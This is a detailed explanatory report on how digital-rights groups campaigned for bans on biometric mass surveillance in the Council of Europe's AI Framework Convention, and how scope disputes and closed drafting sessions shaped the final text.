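# The civil-society campaign for red lines in the Council of Europe AI Convention

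## What was being negotiated, and who campaigned?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments negotiated it between 2022 and 2024 at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states. Digital-rights and human-rights groups pressed the negotiators to include red lines, meaning uses of AI that the law forbids regardless of safeguards. Above all, they wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as cameras that try to recognise everyone who walks past. The final Convention does not ban any specific use of AI, and Article 16(4) leaves each state to assess whether it needs a ban.

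### An organisation that is not the European Union

The Council of Europe is easily confused with the European Council, and it keeps a web page explaining the difference. The European Council is the EU institution in which the 27 member states set the Union's political direction. The Council of Europe is a separate body, founded in 1949, that is home to the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court that oversees it. Its members are all the EU states and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. National parliaments appoint the 306 members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whereas voters elect the European Parliament directly.

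For a campaign seeking a ban, the difference in legal force matters most. EU law can, under certain conditions, take direct effect in every member state, so a ban in the AI Act, the regulation that the EU was negotiating in the same years, would reach all 27 EU countries. The Council of Europe has no such legislative power, according to *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe*, a handbook it published in 1999. Its treaties bind only the states that choose to ratify them, so a ban in the Convention would reach only those states.

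The Council of Europe can offer geographical reach because states outside Europe may join its treaties. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, took part in these negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's announcement of the Convention's adoption. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, found that many EU governments and the European Commission put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. That preference works against red lines, since each named prohibition could give some government a reason to stay out.

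### From committee draft to binding law

According to the Council of Europe's *Practical Guide of the Treaty Office* (2020), an expert committee usually drafts the treaty, PACE gives an opinion, the Committee of Ministers adopts the text, and states then sign and ratify it. The Committee of Ministers is the organisation's executive, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, whose deputies handle much of the business. It also decides at the outset whether there will be a treaty and sets the drafting committee's terms of reference.

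Government representatives sit on the drafting committee, and they rarely vote. According to the 1999 handbook, a text that a majority pushes through is less likely to be ratified, so committees look for unanimity. Committees can also admit outside organisations as observers, who have no vote. Under the rules of the time, observers could speak or submit papers with the chair's permission, but their proposals went to a vote only if a committee member sponsored them. The AI negotiators worked under a 2021 resolution, and their observers had no vote either, so a group that wanted a red line in the text needed a government to take it up.

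The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has more standing than an observer but not much more power over the wording. In 1998 it asked for the right to approve every draft treaty before adoption. The Committee of Ministers agreed only to consult it, except on purely technical treaties. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* (2024) records that PACE endorsed the draft Convention by 66 votes to 0. The amendments it attached were therefore only advice. One of them, in PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), would have made the wording of Article 16(4) firmer, but the ministers adopted the text without it.

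The Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty by two-thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit on the Committee. The wording is then final, but it does not yet bind anyone. The Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms defines signature as an expression of a state's intention to join. A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it need not carry out the treaty's provisions. A state gives its definitive consent by ratifying the treaty, and it becomes a Party once the treaty is in force. A government may vote for a treaty and sign it but never ratify it.

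The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. In June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed twenty states and the EU as signatories. Of these, only the EU had ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026.

The committee usually writes an explanatory report alongside each draft, commenting on the treaty article by article. Lawyers consult the report when the treaty's wording is unclear, although only the Parties can give an authoritative interpretation. Negotiators and campaigners therefore argue over the report's wording as well.

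### The dates

The Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied a possible treaty from 2019 to 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), opened its first full meeting in Rome on 4 April 2022 and finalised the text in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

CAHAI consulted widely in the spring of 2021 and received 260 responses, by Hoxtell's count. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) shows that delegations at the first CAI plenary unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument open to interested non-member states. This settled early on that there would be a binding treaty, but not what obligations it would contain. The European Commission had no formal mandate to negotiate until November 2022. Hoxtell reports that its officials deliberately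 held the process back until they had one, so negotiations began in earnest only in the spring of 2023.

The CAI met ten times and published its working text three times: a revised "zero draft" in February 2023, a consolidated draft in July 2023, and the outcome of the second reading after its December 2023 meeting. These were the versions that people outside the negotiations could read and criticise.

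### Red lines, bans and moratoriums

Campaigners use "red line" and "ban" almost interchangeably. A ban is the legal act that draws a red line, and ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression organisation that studied such campaigns around the world, considers legislation the clearest way to draw one. A moratorium is a temporary ban, which the authorities lift when set conditions are met. It allows time to find out whether a technology's harms can be reduced and whether the safeguards are good enough. People who ask for a moratorium can still accept that the harms may prove reducible and the safeguards good enough, whereas those who ask for a red line hold that no safeguard would be enough.

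Real bans are seldom as absolute as the definition. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the first American city ban on official use of facial recognition in 2019, and Berkeley, Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, were among the cities that followed. ARTICLE 19 found that some of these laws only stop city officials from buying or using the software themselves, while others also stop them from using results that a third party obtained with it. Many make exceptions, for instance for missing persons or for criminal investigations, where a mistake can lead to an arrest. A few cities later reversed their bans.

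A blanket exemption can leave an even larger gap in a treaty. It excludes a whole field, such as national security, without case-by-case justification. Red lines do not apply in the exempted field, so the campaigners had to argue about the Convention's scope as well as about bans.

Biometric mass surveillance means identifying or tracking people in public by their faces, gait or other bodily traits, without suspicion of each person. Not all face recognition is of this kind. As an example of mass surveillance, suppose the police put a camera at the entrance to a railway station and load it with a watchlist of 500 wanted people. Ten thousand travellers pass in a morning. The software turns each face into a string of numbers and compares it with all 500 entries, making five million comparisons. Even if it wrongly declared a match only once in every million comparisons, it would pick out about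 five people who were not on the list, and an officer might stop each of them.

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it stores a description of the owner's face, which the owner chose to record, and checks whether the face in front of it matches. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. The station camera performs identification, or one-to-many matching. A phone owner who dislikes the feature can switch it off and type a code, but travellers can avoid the camera only by taking the bus. To find one wanted person, the system must process every face that passes, nearly all of them belonging to people the police have no reason to suspect of anything. Deleting the non-matches a second later shortens the storage but doesn't undo the scan.

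The example also separates two arguments for a ban. The first concerns error. Five travellers are stopped by mistake, and in practice more of them would come from groups whose faces the software reads badly. Better software weakens this argument. The second concerns the scan itself and the power it gives to whoever runs the camera, and it would hold even if the error rate fell to zero. ARTICLE 19 reports that campaigners warn one another against relying on inaccuracy alone, because a more accurate system is also more effective for surveillance. Only the second argument supports a red line, since if error were the whole problem, a moratorium until the software improved would be enough.

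### The groups

The campaign had no single leader or membership list. Most of its central groups worked inside the CAI, with a seat at the plenary. The CAI's terms of reference, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* (2024), carried over the organisations that had been observers at CAHAI. Among them were AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis. The list also included Human Rights Watch and bodies with quite different interests, such as the International Chamber of Commerce, so observer status is a poor guide to what an organisation wanted from the treaty. In total, 68 representatives of civil society and industry joined the CAI as observers, according to the French version of the explanatory report, the Council of Europe's *Rapport explicatif* (2024).

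The Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations of the Council of Europe (CINGO) had a slightly different status. It is part of the Council of Europe's own structure, and the terms of reference class it as a "participant", like PACE and the European Court of Human Rights. This made little difference in the plenary, since participants of this kind could attend but not vote. On the opening day, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a legal organisation that works on civic freedoms, announced in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) that it would represent CINGO. The attendance record for Rome, the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022), lists ECNL's senior legal adviser, Francesca Fanucci, under CINGO's name.

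Several of these groups had been working together before the CAI existed. The day after CAHAI's last session, four of them published a statement asking above all for a place in the coming negotiations (AlgorithmWatch, *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*). A larger group signed a letter to the CAI's chair and secretariat on 4 July 2023, after states had excluded them from the drafting group. The eleven signatories listed in EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) include the consumer federation BEUC and the criminal-justice group Fair Trials. One is listed only as "COE", which presumably means CINGO.

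| Group | What it is | Place in the CAI's terms of reference | Signed after CAHAI's last session (2021) | Signed the July 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Berlin-based research and advocacy group on automated decisions | Observer | Yes | Yes |
| Access Now | International digital-rights organisation | Observer | No | Yes |
| CAIDP | US-based group for AI policy research and advocacy | Observer | No | Yes |
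| Global Partners Digital | London-based group on human rights in digital policy | Observer | Yes | Yes |
| Homo Digitalis | Greek digital-rights organisation | Observer | Yes | Yes |
| CINGO, through ECNL | Voice of international NGOs in the Council of Europe | Participant | Yes | Probably, as "COE" |
| EDRi | European network of digital-rights groups | Not named | No | No |
| Amnesty International | Worldwide human-rights organisation | Not named | No | No |

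Neither of the last two organisations in the table, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Amnesty International, is named under the joint statements of April 2022 and January 2023, or under the March 2024 letter as AlgorithmWatch posted it. EDRi is a network whose members include several groups in the table, among them ECNL. It brought the July 2023 letter to a wider audience by republishing ECNL's article about it, but did not sign the letter. Amnesty International made its own submission. The original list does not show every organisation that later took part as an observer, because the terms of reference allowed others to apply for observer status, and at its first plenary the CAI began a written procedure on admitting the International Commission of Jurists.

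## Which uses did the groups want banned, and how did their demands change?

The groups issued four joint texts during the negotiations, but only the January 2023 text named uses that the Convention should prohibit. These were discriminatory uses of biometrics and systems that lead to mass surveillance by police or migration authorities. Six months later, the groups asked only that each state provide for bans where it found them necessary, and in March 2024 they left bans out. They maintained their demands about scope, meaning which actors and activities the treaty covers, throughout the negotiations.

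### The four joint texts

Five groups published their *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of the Inaugural Meeting* (2022) on 4 April 2022, the day the CAI first met. CAHAI's final recommendations had leaned towards a narrower treaty. The groups warned that they would oppose any instrument that left out national security or "dual use" systems, which have both military and civilian uses. A great many AI systems are dual use, such as software that can pick out vehicles in drone footage or count cars at a junction, so a treaty that excluded everything with a possible military use would have covered very little.

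The five did not ask for a ban, although the idea was already being discussed. Global Partners Digital recalled in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that CAHAI's final report had given examples of systems that might pose an unacceptable risk. The examples were biometric systems that identify people or infer their characteristics or emotions, particularly if they lead to mass surveillance, and social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour to decide who gets essential services.

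BEUC and Homo Digitalis joined the original five groups for the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* of 28 January 2023. The third of its eleven requests was to "prohibit AI systems that pose an unacceptable or unmitigable risk to human rights". This is a demand for a red line because an "unmitigable" risk is one that no safeguard can reduce to an acceptable level. As examples, the groups gave "inherently discriminatory uses of biometrics" and systems that lead to mass surveillance in law enforcement or migration. They did not mention uses such as a supermarket chain scanning its customers' faces, though their list was open-ended.

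On 4 July 2023, eleven groups signed *Negotiations of Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2023), in which they also protested against their exclusion from the drafting group. Bans were now the sixth of eight objectives. The groups asked for "clear guidelines and criteria" for prohibitions and wanted each Party to provide for a ban or moratorium on certain applications where "considered appropriate and necessary", but they didn't name any applications.

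This was a much weaker request. Under the January wording, the Convention itself would have set the same bans for every Party, whereas the July wording would have allowed one government to ban live face recognition in stations while its neighbour decided that no ban was necessary. Strict common criteria could have narrowed that freedom, but the groups did not propose any. The request was also close to what the revised zero draft already provided. Global Partners Digital had pointed out in April that this draft contained no explicit prohibitions and only required states to make bans and moratoriums possible in domestic law.

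The last joint text, the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), is dated 5 March 2024. AlgorithmWatch posted it with 92 signatories, and a later version on ECNL's website lists 101, with EDRi among the additions. Most of the organisations, including the European Broadcasting Union, Reporters Without Borders and Wikimedia Deutschland, had not signed the earlier statements. The signatories made two demands, both about the convention's scope.

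| Date | Signatories | Request on bans | Request on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2022 | 5 | None | Cover national security and civilian uses of dual-use systems |
| 28 January 2023 | 7 | Prohibit systems of unacceptable or unmitigable risk, such as discriminatory biometrics and mass surveillance in policing or migration | Cover the public and private sectors, national security and dual use |
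| 4 July 2023 | 11 | Set criteria; each Party to provide for a ban or moratorium where "appropriate and necessary" | Cover the public and private sectors, national security and defence |
| 5 March 2024 | 92, later 101 | None | Cover the public and private sectors equally; no blanket exemptions for national security and defence |

### Comments on the zero draft

In 2022 the negotiators had a zero draft, the chair's first proposal, that contained bans in Article 14. The article prohibited social scoring for access to essential services if it led to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages, and barred public authorities from using biometrics "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals". A third clause was meant to cover other uses by public authorities that had no place in a democratic society. The CAI's secretariat gathered the reactions in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of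 Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), a restricted document that the civil-liberties group Statewatch later published with its article *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The biometric ban could be read in two ways. If "identify" referred to individuals, public authorities could not use face recognition on anyone. If it referred to emotions, the ban covered only software that claims to read or classify people's feelings. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), a human-rights organisation of judges and lawyers, read it the second, narrower way and proposed wording that expressly banned using biometrics "to identify individuals". It also wanted the third clause to apply to private companies.

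ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, also read the clause as a ban on emotion recognition and asked for a much wider ban. Its draft covered public and private spaces, online and offline. It would have forbidden matching a person against a database of many people, sorting people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation, and assessing their personality, intentions or beliefs. Only healthcare would have been exempt. ALLAI saw no sensible reason to bind only public authorities, since private firms rival them in power, and feared that doing so would further strengthen the large technology companies. It also proposed a ban on AI that harms people by deceiving them or exploiting their vulnerabilities.

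The Istanbul Bar Association, an outside commenter, suggested a limited exception to the biometric ban for policing. Like ALLAI, it also questioned why the ban covered only the public sector.

Several governments had doubts about bans of any kind. Japan thought all three prohibitions were too ambitious. Sweden asked why the chair had chosen these systems, which the accompanying report called examples, and how the CAI would decide the final list. Türkiye, by contrast, thought the draft was too general and wanted the CAI to bring back CAHAI's more detailed work on bans and moratoriums.

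Malta agreed that social scoring needed regulation, but objected that the proposed rules restricted the use of AI in an activity rather than the activity itself. This is a fair point about social scoring, since a clerk can keep a score on paper and do the same harm. It is weaker against face recognition, because no police force has enough officers to recognise everyone who walks through a station, so the activity would not exist without the software.

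### A ban or safeguards?

The groups gave few reasons in their joint texts for preferring a ban to safeguards. One reason they touched on is the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities because they may be watched. A trade unionist might stay away from a demonstration if the police can identify every face in the crowd. Rules on deleting the data afterwards may not help much, because the unionist has to decide whether to attend before any data is deleted. The groups raised this effect in April 2022 to argue that the convention should cover national security. They said it was worse for people already at risk of discrimination, but offered no evidence of its size.

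Discrimination is a separate reason for a ban. According to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, AlgorithmWatch had joined a campaign of around 177 organisations for an outright ban on biometric recognition, which they said enables discriminatory surveillance. Better software can reduce errors, but the police could still discriminate in where they put cameras and whom they put on the watchlist. Türkiye's comments on the zero draft describe a similar problem, in which a system summarises crime data that the authorities gathered mostly in minority neighbourhoods, and its reports appear to show that minorities commit most of the crime.

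As the ICJ explained, human-rights law lets a state restrict privacy or freedom of assembly only by law and only as far as is necessary and proportionate to the aim. The station camera in the earlier example scans ten thousand travellers in a morning to look for 500 people. The legal case for a red line depends on the claim that scanning people without suspicion fails this test however carefully the police run the system. If it does, lawmakers can settle the question in advance instead of waiting for courts to reach the same answer each time.

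For support, the ICJ cited Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who in September 2021 called on states to ban AI applications "that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". She also asked for a moratorium on high-risk systems until adequate safeguards are in place, and the ICJ's summary lists remote real-time facial recognition as a candidate for the moratorium. Her call therefore supports a moratorium on the technology but not a red line.

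In the same compilation, Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, argued that police should use facial recognition only under strict legal safeguards, but that it could then improve public safety. Microsoft wanted suppliers to test their software for differences in performance between demographic groups, correct any they found and let outsiders run tests too. Police forces would repeat the tests in real operating conditions, which can change the results considerably, and publish a policy on how and where they use the system. The law would forbid uses based on characteristics such as religion, ethnicity or political views.

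There is a stronger case for regulated use than the one Microsoft made. If someone abducted a child and the police had a photograph of the suspect, they could ask a judge for permission to search the cameras at one station for that face for three hours, deleting all other scans immediately. A judge might well find this proportionate, but a red line would forbid it. The proportionality test exists to distinguish a case like this from the permanent surveillance of a city. The groups insisted on case-by-case assessment when governments invoked national security, so it is a little awkward for them to reject it here.

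A campaigner could reply that the three-hour search needs the same cameras and software as permanent surveillance. Once a city has installed them, only the rules prevent wider use, and a later government can change the rules. People at the demonstration also cannot tell whether a search is running that day. The strength of this reply depends on how far one trusts courts and police to keep to the limits, and that trust varies a great deal across the dozens of countries the negotiators were writing for.

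### How scope became the main dispute

A ban would have had little effect if the treaty did not apply to whoever ran the cameras. The zero draft covered both public and private actors and excluded only national defence, and ALLAI welcomed it as having fewer exceptions than the proposed EU AI Act. By the time the CAI published its draft of 18 December 2023, the treatment of the private sector and national security was open again, with three competing options for the first and four for the second. Under one of the private-sector options, the Convention would apply directly only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, while Parties took "appropriate steps" on everyone else.

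The United States was the main opponent of binding duties on companies, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Hoxtell's interviews suggest a domestic reason. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration had little authority over private firms without new legislation. US negotiators therefore wanted an "opt-in", which would leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. The European Commission wanted an "opt-out", which would include companies unless a government exempted them. Governments could have excluded their companies under either model, but the opt-out would have required them to exempt those companies from a human-rights treaty publicly.

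The talks stalled over whether the treaty should cover private companies at the plenary of 23–26 January 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States and its allies threatened not to sign a treaty that did. CADE reported in *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* that hundreds of AI experts signed a separate open letter sponsored by CAIDP that month. While the last plenary was meeting, CAIDP's president, Merve Hickok, and a co-author argued in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (Hickok and Shattuck, 2024) that the challenges were clearest in the private sector, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and credit.

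On national security, the United States and the EU seem to have changed places. Hoxtell reports that US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments with poor human-rights records could not join and then carry on as before in the name of security. The EU's member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act as well, so the Commission had no mandate to agree. The United States eventually gave way. This account rests on a small number of interviews, and Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the public records of the plenaries do not show individual states' positions. But two ICJ lawyers, Babická and Giacomin, give a similar account of the EU side in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, writing that the Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed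 exclusively for national security and defence.

CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) sets out the groups' legal case against the exemption. The European Convention on Human Rights already lets states restrict certain rights for national security if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. CINGO argued that governments could not rely on these conditions where the new treaty did not apply, because the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel are not bound by the European Convention. It proposed either leaving national security out of the text, so that courts would weigh it in the usual way, or mentioning it only as a ground for restrictions that meet the usual conditions.

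The groups did not explain in any of their joint texts why they stopped asking for bans. They may have done so because scope was still undecided in early 2024 and, if Hoxtell's interviews are right, each of the open letter's two demands had a powerful supporter among the negotiators. They also needed a letter that a hundred organisations could all sign. At least one of the groups, Global Partners Digital, still supported red lines. In *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), it called scope the most contentious issue of the negotiations but also counted the absence of red lines among the treaty's shortcomings. It was still possible to press both points late in the negotiations, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data-protection watchdog, did in its statement for the last plenary.

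### The final wording of Article 3

Article 3 applies the Convention in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs face recognition for the police under contract. For all other private activity, each Party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the Convention's object and purpose. It must also declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration at any time.

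Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the opt-in. That is right about the detailed obligations, but unlike the original American proposal, the Convention does not let any Party ignore the private sector entirely. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the duty is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can count. Global Partners Digital took this to include self-regulation, and PACE called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". Babická and Giacomin found that, of the first ten signatories, only Norway had declared that it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors.

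On national security, a Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The text adds an understanding that such activities respect international law, including human-rights law, and democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this addition as a success for civil society, but the December draft already had similar and arguably stronger language. One of its four options exempted activities to protect "essential" security interests, and only "if" they complied with international law. The final version has neither word. It also lacks the necessity test found in another option, the one closest to CINGO's second proposal.

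For these activities, the exemption lets a Party set aside only the duties that the Convention itself creates, such as assessing the risks of an AI system and considering whether to ban it. According to the explanatory report, other treaties, including the UN's human-rights covenants, still apply to the states they bind.

The Convention excludes national defence completely. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which places defence outside the organisation's remit. In 2022, the ICJ had asked them to delete the exclusion, arguing that human-rights law also applies in wartime and that military technology is often put to civilian use later. On dual-use systems, the groups largely got what they had asked for in April 2022. The explanatory report keeps these systems within the treaty insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security.

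The Convention also covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. It therefore applies when police use the station camera to look for wanted criminals, but the state need not apply it when an intelligence service uses the same camera to look for foreign agents. Article 3 provides no test for cases in between, such as a search for a suspected terrorist, and the government that runs the camera will usually be the first to decide whether the Convention applies.

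## Why were the groups kept out of the drafting sessions, and did it matter?

In September 2022 the CAI assigned the writing of the Convention to a drafting group that only potential Parties could join. Officials later said this made the talks quicker and franker. Civil-society groups could still comment before and after each drafting session, but they could not see which government wanted what. This weakened their lobbying, but it probably was not why they failed to get the bans, because the Chair's revised draft had dropped the named bans before the drafting group first met.

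### The decision of September 2022

The CAI set up the drafting group at its second plenary, on 21–23 September 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session, "some Delegations" wanted a smaller group to write the draft. They also wanted to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing on its main elements. Other delegations preferred several working groups dealing with different questions in parallel, but sceptics thought these would be too hard to coordinate. The committee chose a single group of "potential Parties" that would report to the plenary.

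That phrase determined who could attend the drafting sessions. The United States could join the treaty, so its delegates could take part even though it is not a member of the Council of Europe. CINGO is part of the Council of Europe's own structure, but a body of NGOs cannot ratify a treaty, so it was excluded along with the observers and companies.

Meanwhile, the CAI was admitting more organisations to the plenary. Fair Trials and the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation became observers in September, and BEUC and three others followed in January.

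### The letter and the Chair's reply

AlgorithmWatch, CINGO, Homo Digitalis, CAIDP, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association wrote to the CAI's Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, to object and to ask to join the drafting group or at least observe it. The third plenary discussed their letter on 11–13 January 2023, and the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) gives both sides.

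At the meeting, the groups asked for "passive participation", which would have let them sit in on the drafting without taking part. CINGO's representative stressed its special status with the Council of Europe. Four member-state delegations, which the report does not name, supported closer observation.

Schneider said that the committee had already made its decision, so its voting members would have to say whether they wanted to revise it. He agreed that openness mattered but said that the Council of Europe's practice of involving outsiders in treaty-making did not mean opening every step to everyone. He added that civil society, academics and industry had been heavily involved in CAHAI's work, which fed into the zero draft, and that the revised zero draft also reflected comments from all delegations, including observers.

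He then explained that a plenary would come before and after every session of the drafting group. At the first plenary, anyone present could comment and propose wording for the drafters to consider. Within a few days of the drafting session, everyone in the plenary would receive the new text and the reasons for the changes. They could then comment and propose wording again, up to and during the next plenary.

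Suppose AlgorithmWatch had proposed a ban on face recognition in railway stations. Under this procedure it could put its wording to the drafters and find out within days whether they had used it. If they had not, it might not learn why, since Schneider promised reasons only for changes to the text. It also would not learn that, say, three governments had supported the ban and one had blocked it.

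The committee noted the groups' concerns, upheld its decision and endorsed Schneider's procedure.

### Who wanted the sessions closed?

The official reports do not name the states that asked for a closed group. In passages that Statewatch quoted, the news outlet Euractiv reported that the exclusion was "based on a request of the US to avoid countries' positions becoming public". It also reported that the committee had never formally decided on the American proposal, but that the secretariat had recorded it in the minutes as a decision. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the United States had pressured the secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature.

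The claim about the minutes is hard to reconcile with the documents. The Council of Europe's list of decisions is dated 23 September 2022, the last day of the second plenary, and already includes the drafting group and its membership. It also records that the committee adopted it before closing the meeting. The fuller report is weaker evidence because it is dated 13 January 2023, after the dispute had begun, and the committee amended it before adopting it.

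The secretariat may have written the item into the September list, and delegates may have approved it without realising what they had agreed to. By January, however, the delegates knew exactly what was at issue, and the committee chose not to reverse the decision when it had the chance.

Euractiv's account of the American request is more plausible. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes of CAIDP also blamed "non-Member States" in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Hoxtell found that officials defended the states-only group as a way to speed up the talks and allow franker discussion, since countries' positions had been leaking. This is close to the motive Euractiv reported, although Hoxtell relied partly on press coverage for it.

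The United States had no vote in the CAI, so it could ask for closed sessions but needed the member states to agree. They confirmed the arrangement in January. Statewatch's summary, that civil society was excluded "at the behest of the USA", therefore understates the European governments' responsibility.

Their argument about frankness has some merit. A delegate might be willing to compromise on national security in return for stronger rights of appeal, but might not say so if the press would report the offer. Secrecy also allows a government to support a ban in public and oppose it in the drafting group.

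### The groups' objections

In their *Civil Society Statement* of 4 July 2023, eleven organisations complained that states had excluded them from both the formal and the informal meetings of the drafting group. They argued that this broke the CAI's own terms of reference, under which it was to help strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society". Hoxtell agrees that the exclusion went against these terms.

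This legal point is weaker than it looks, because the Council of Europe's instruction begins with "where relevant", which the groups left out of their quotation, and does not mention drafting sessions. A committee that let observers speak and propose wording at every plenary could argue that it had complied.

The comparison with CAHAI is more persuasive. Hickok and her co-authors recalled that civil society had taken part in all of CAHAI's meetings for two years and had worked with national delegations and the secretariat on its proposals. According to Hoxtell, outside organisations could also join CAHAI's working groups. The CAI was continuing the same project, so the groups had reason to expect similar access. But CAHAI produced non-binding studies and recommendations, and governments are likely to guard their positions more closely when the text they are negotiating may become law.

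The CAIDP writers also thought the Council of Europe had followed the wrong precedent. They traced the closed sessions to the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which is meant to help police forces cooperate. When the Council of Europe later modernised its data-protection convention, civil society took part and helped shape the result. An AI treaty meant to protect human rights has more in common with the data-protection convention. But officials had another reason to look to the Cybercrime Convention, because they wanted a binding AI standard with global reach. At the September plenary, the director Jan Kleijssen had cited the Cybercrime Convention as an example of such a standard.

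The same article criticised the choice of delegates, arguing that many came from the economic side of government, where they had worked on the EU's AI Act, even though the Council of Europe's mandate called for human-rights experts. The attendance list for September 2022 shows a mixture. Austria, Bulgaria and Ireland sent officials from ministries responsible for the economy, innovation or enterprise, while the Czech Republic and Finland sent lawyers from offices that deal with the European Court of Human Rights.

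### What the closed sessions cost the groups

Hoxtell's interviews suggest that Schneider's procedure worked less well in practice than on paper. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so observers struggled to consult their own members. This was a particular problem for CINGO, which exists to speak for other organisations. If a clause affected asylum seekers, its representative could not send the text to a member that worked with them and ask what was wrong with it.

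Time was also short. According to the plenary dates on the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, only 19 days separated the third plenary from the fourth, and four of the six later gaps during the negotiations were about six weeks long. Governments had trouble with the pace too. In January 2023 Schneider apologised for circulating the revised zero draft late, and the committee asked to receive future documents well in advance.

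Observers often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates acknowledged them. But government officials said the groups' arguments had influenced negotiating positions and changed wording in the treaty and especially in the explanatory report. Hoxtell attributes each account to a single interview, so neither shows how often the groups' comments made a difference.

Hoxtell credits civil society with three gains:

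- Article 16 requires Parties to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- The explanatory report includes additional language, for example on the importance of environmental impact assessments.
- The national-security exemption refers to international law.

The first is the most substantial, but the groups did not have to introduce the idea during the negotiations. The 2022 zero draft already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment, and in January 2023 Schneider proposed that the Convention include a general duty to carry out assessments. The groups may have helped to keep or strengthen that duty. They may also have influenced it earlier, through CAHAI, where they had much better access.

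The closed sessions are hard to blame for the loss of the bans. Schneider and the secretariat finished the revised zero draft the week before the January plenary, and it no longer contained the zero draft's explicit prohibitions. The drafting group first met during that plenary and worked on the final provisions, such as those on signature and entry into force. The bans therefore disappeared while the Chair was still responsible for the text, after governments and observers had sent in comments.

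The drafting group could have restored the bans. When the committee accepted the revised draft as the basis for negotiations, delegations kept the right to argue for provisions from the earlier version. An observer in the room might have encouraged a sympathetic government to do so. But at the January plenary the groups asked only to watch, and several governments had already expressed doubts in writing about bans.

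Industry's experience also suggests that seats in the drafting group mattered less than what governments wanted. Companies were excluded too, yet Hoxtell found that they had few worries about the emerging treaty. They largely limited their input, and far fewer of their representatives attended the plenaries after the CAI published its draft in July 2023. Access had not guaranteed the campaigners success before, either. After two years inside CAHAI, they still feared that its recommendations would "fall short" on human rights, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI*.

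The groups mainly lost information they could have used at home. A campaigner who wanted the Austrian government to sponsor a ban, for example, needed to know whether its delegates had supported one, opposed it or kept quiet. The campaigner could then have gone to members of parliament or the press while the government's position could still change. The official reports seldom attribute positions to individual states, so voters cannot easily hold their governments to account afterwards either.

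Some in CINGO took a harsher view. A month after the negotiations ended, its General Assembly approved the *Terms of Reference* (2024) for a proposed committee on AI. The document said that European and international institutions had "systematically ignored" civil society's role. In the Convention's case this is an overstatement, since the groups spoke at the plenaries and probably won some changes.

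### Seats in the follow-up bodies

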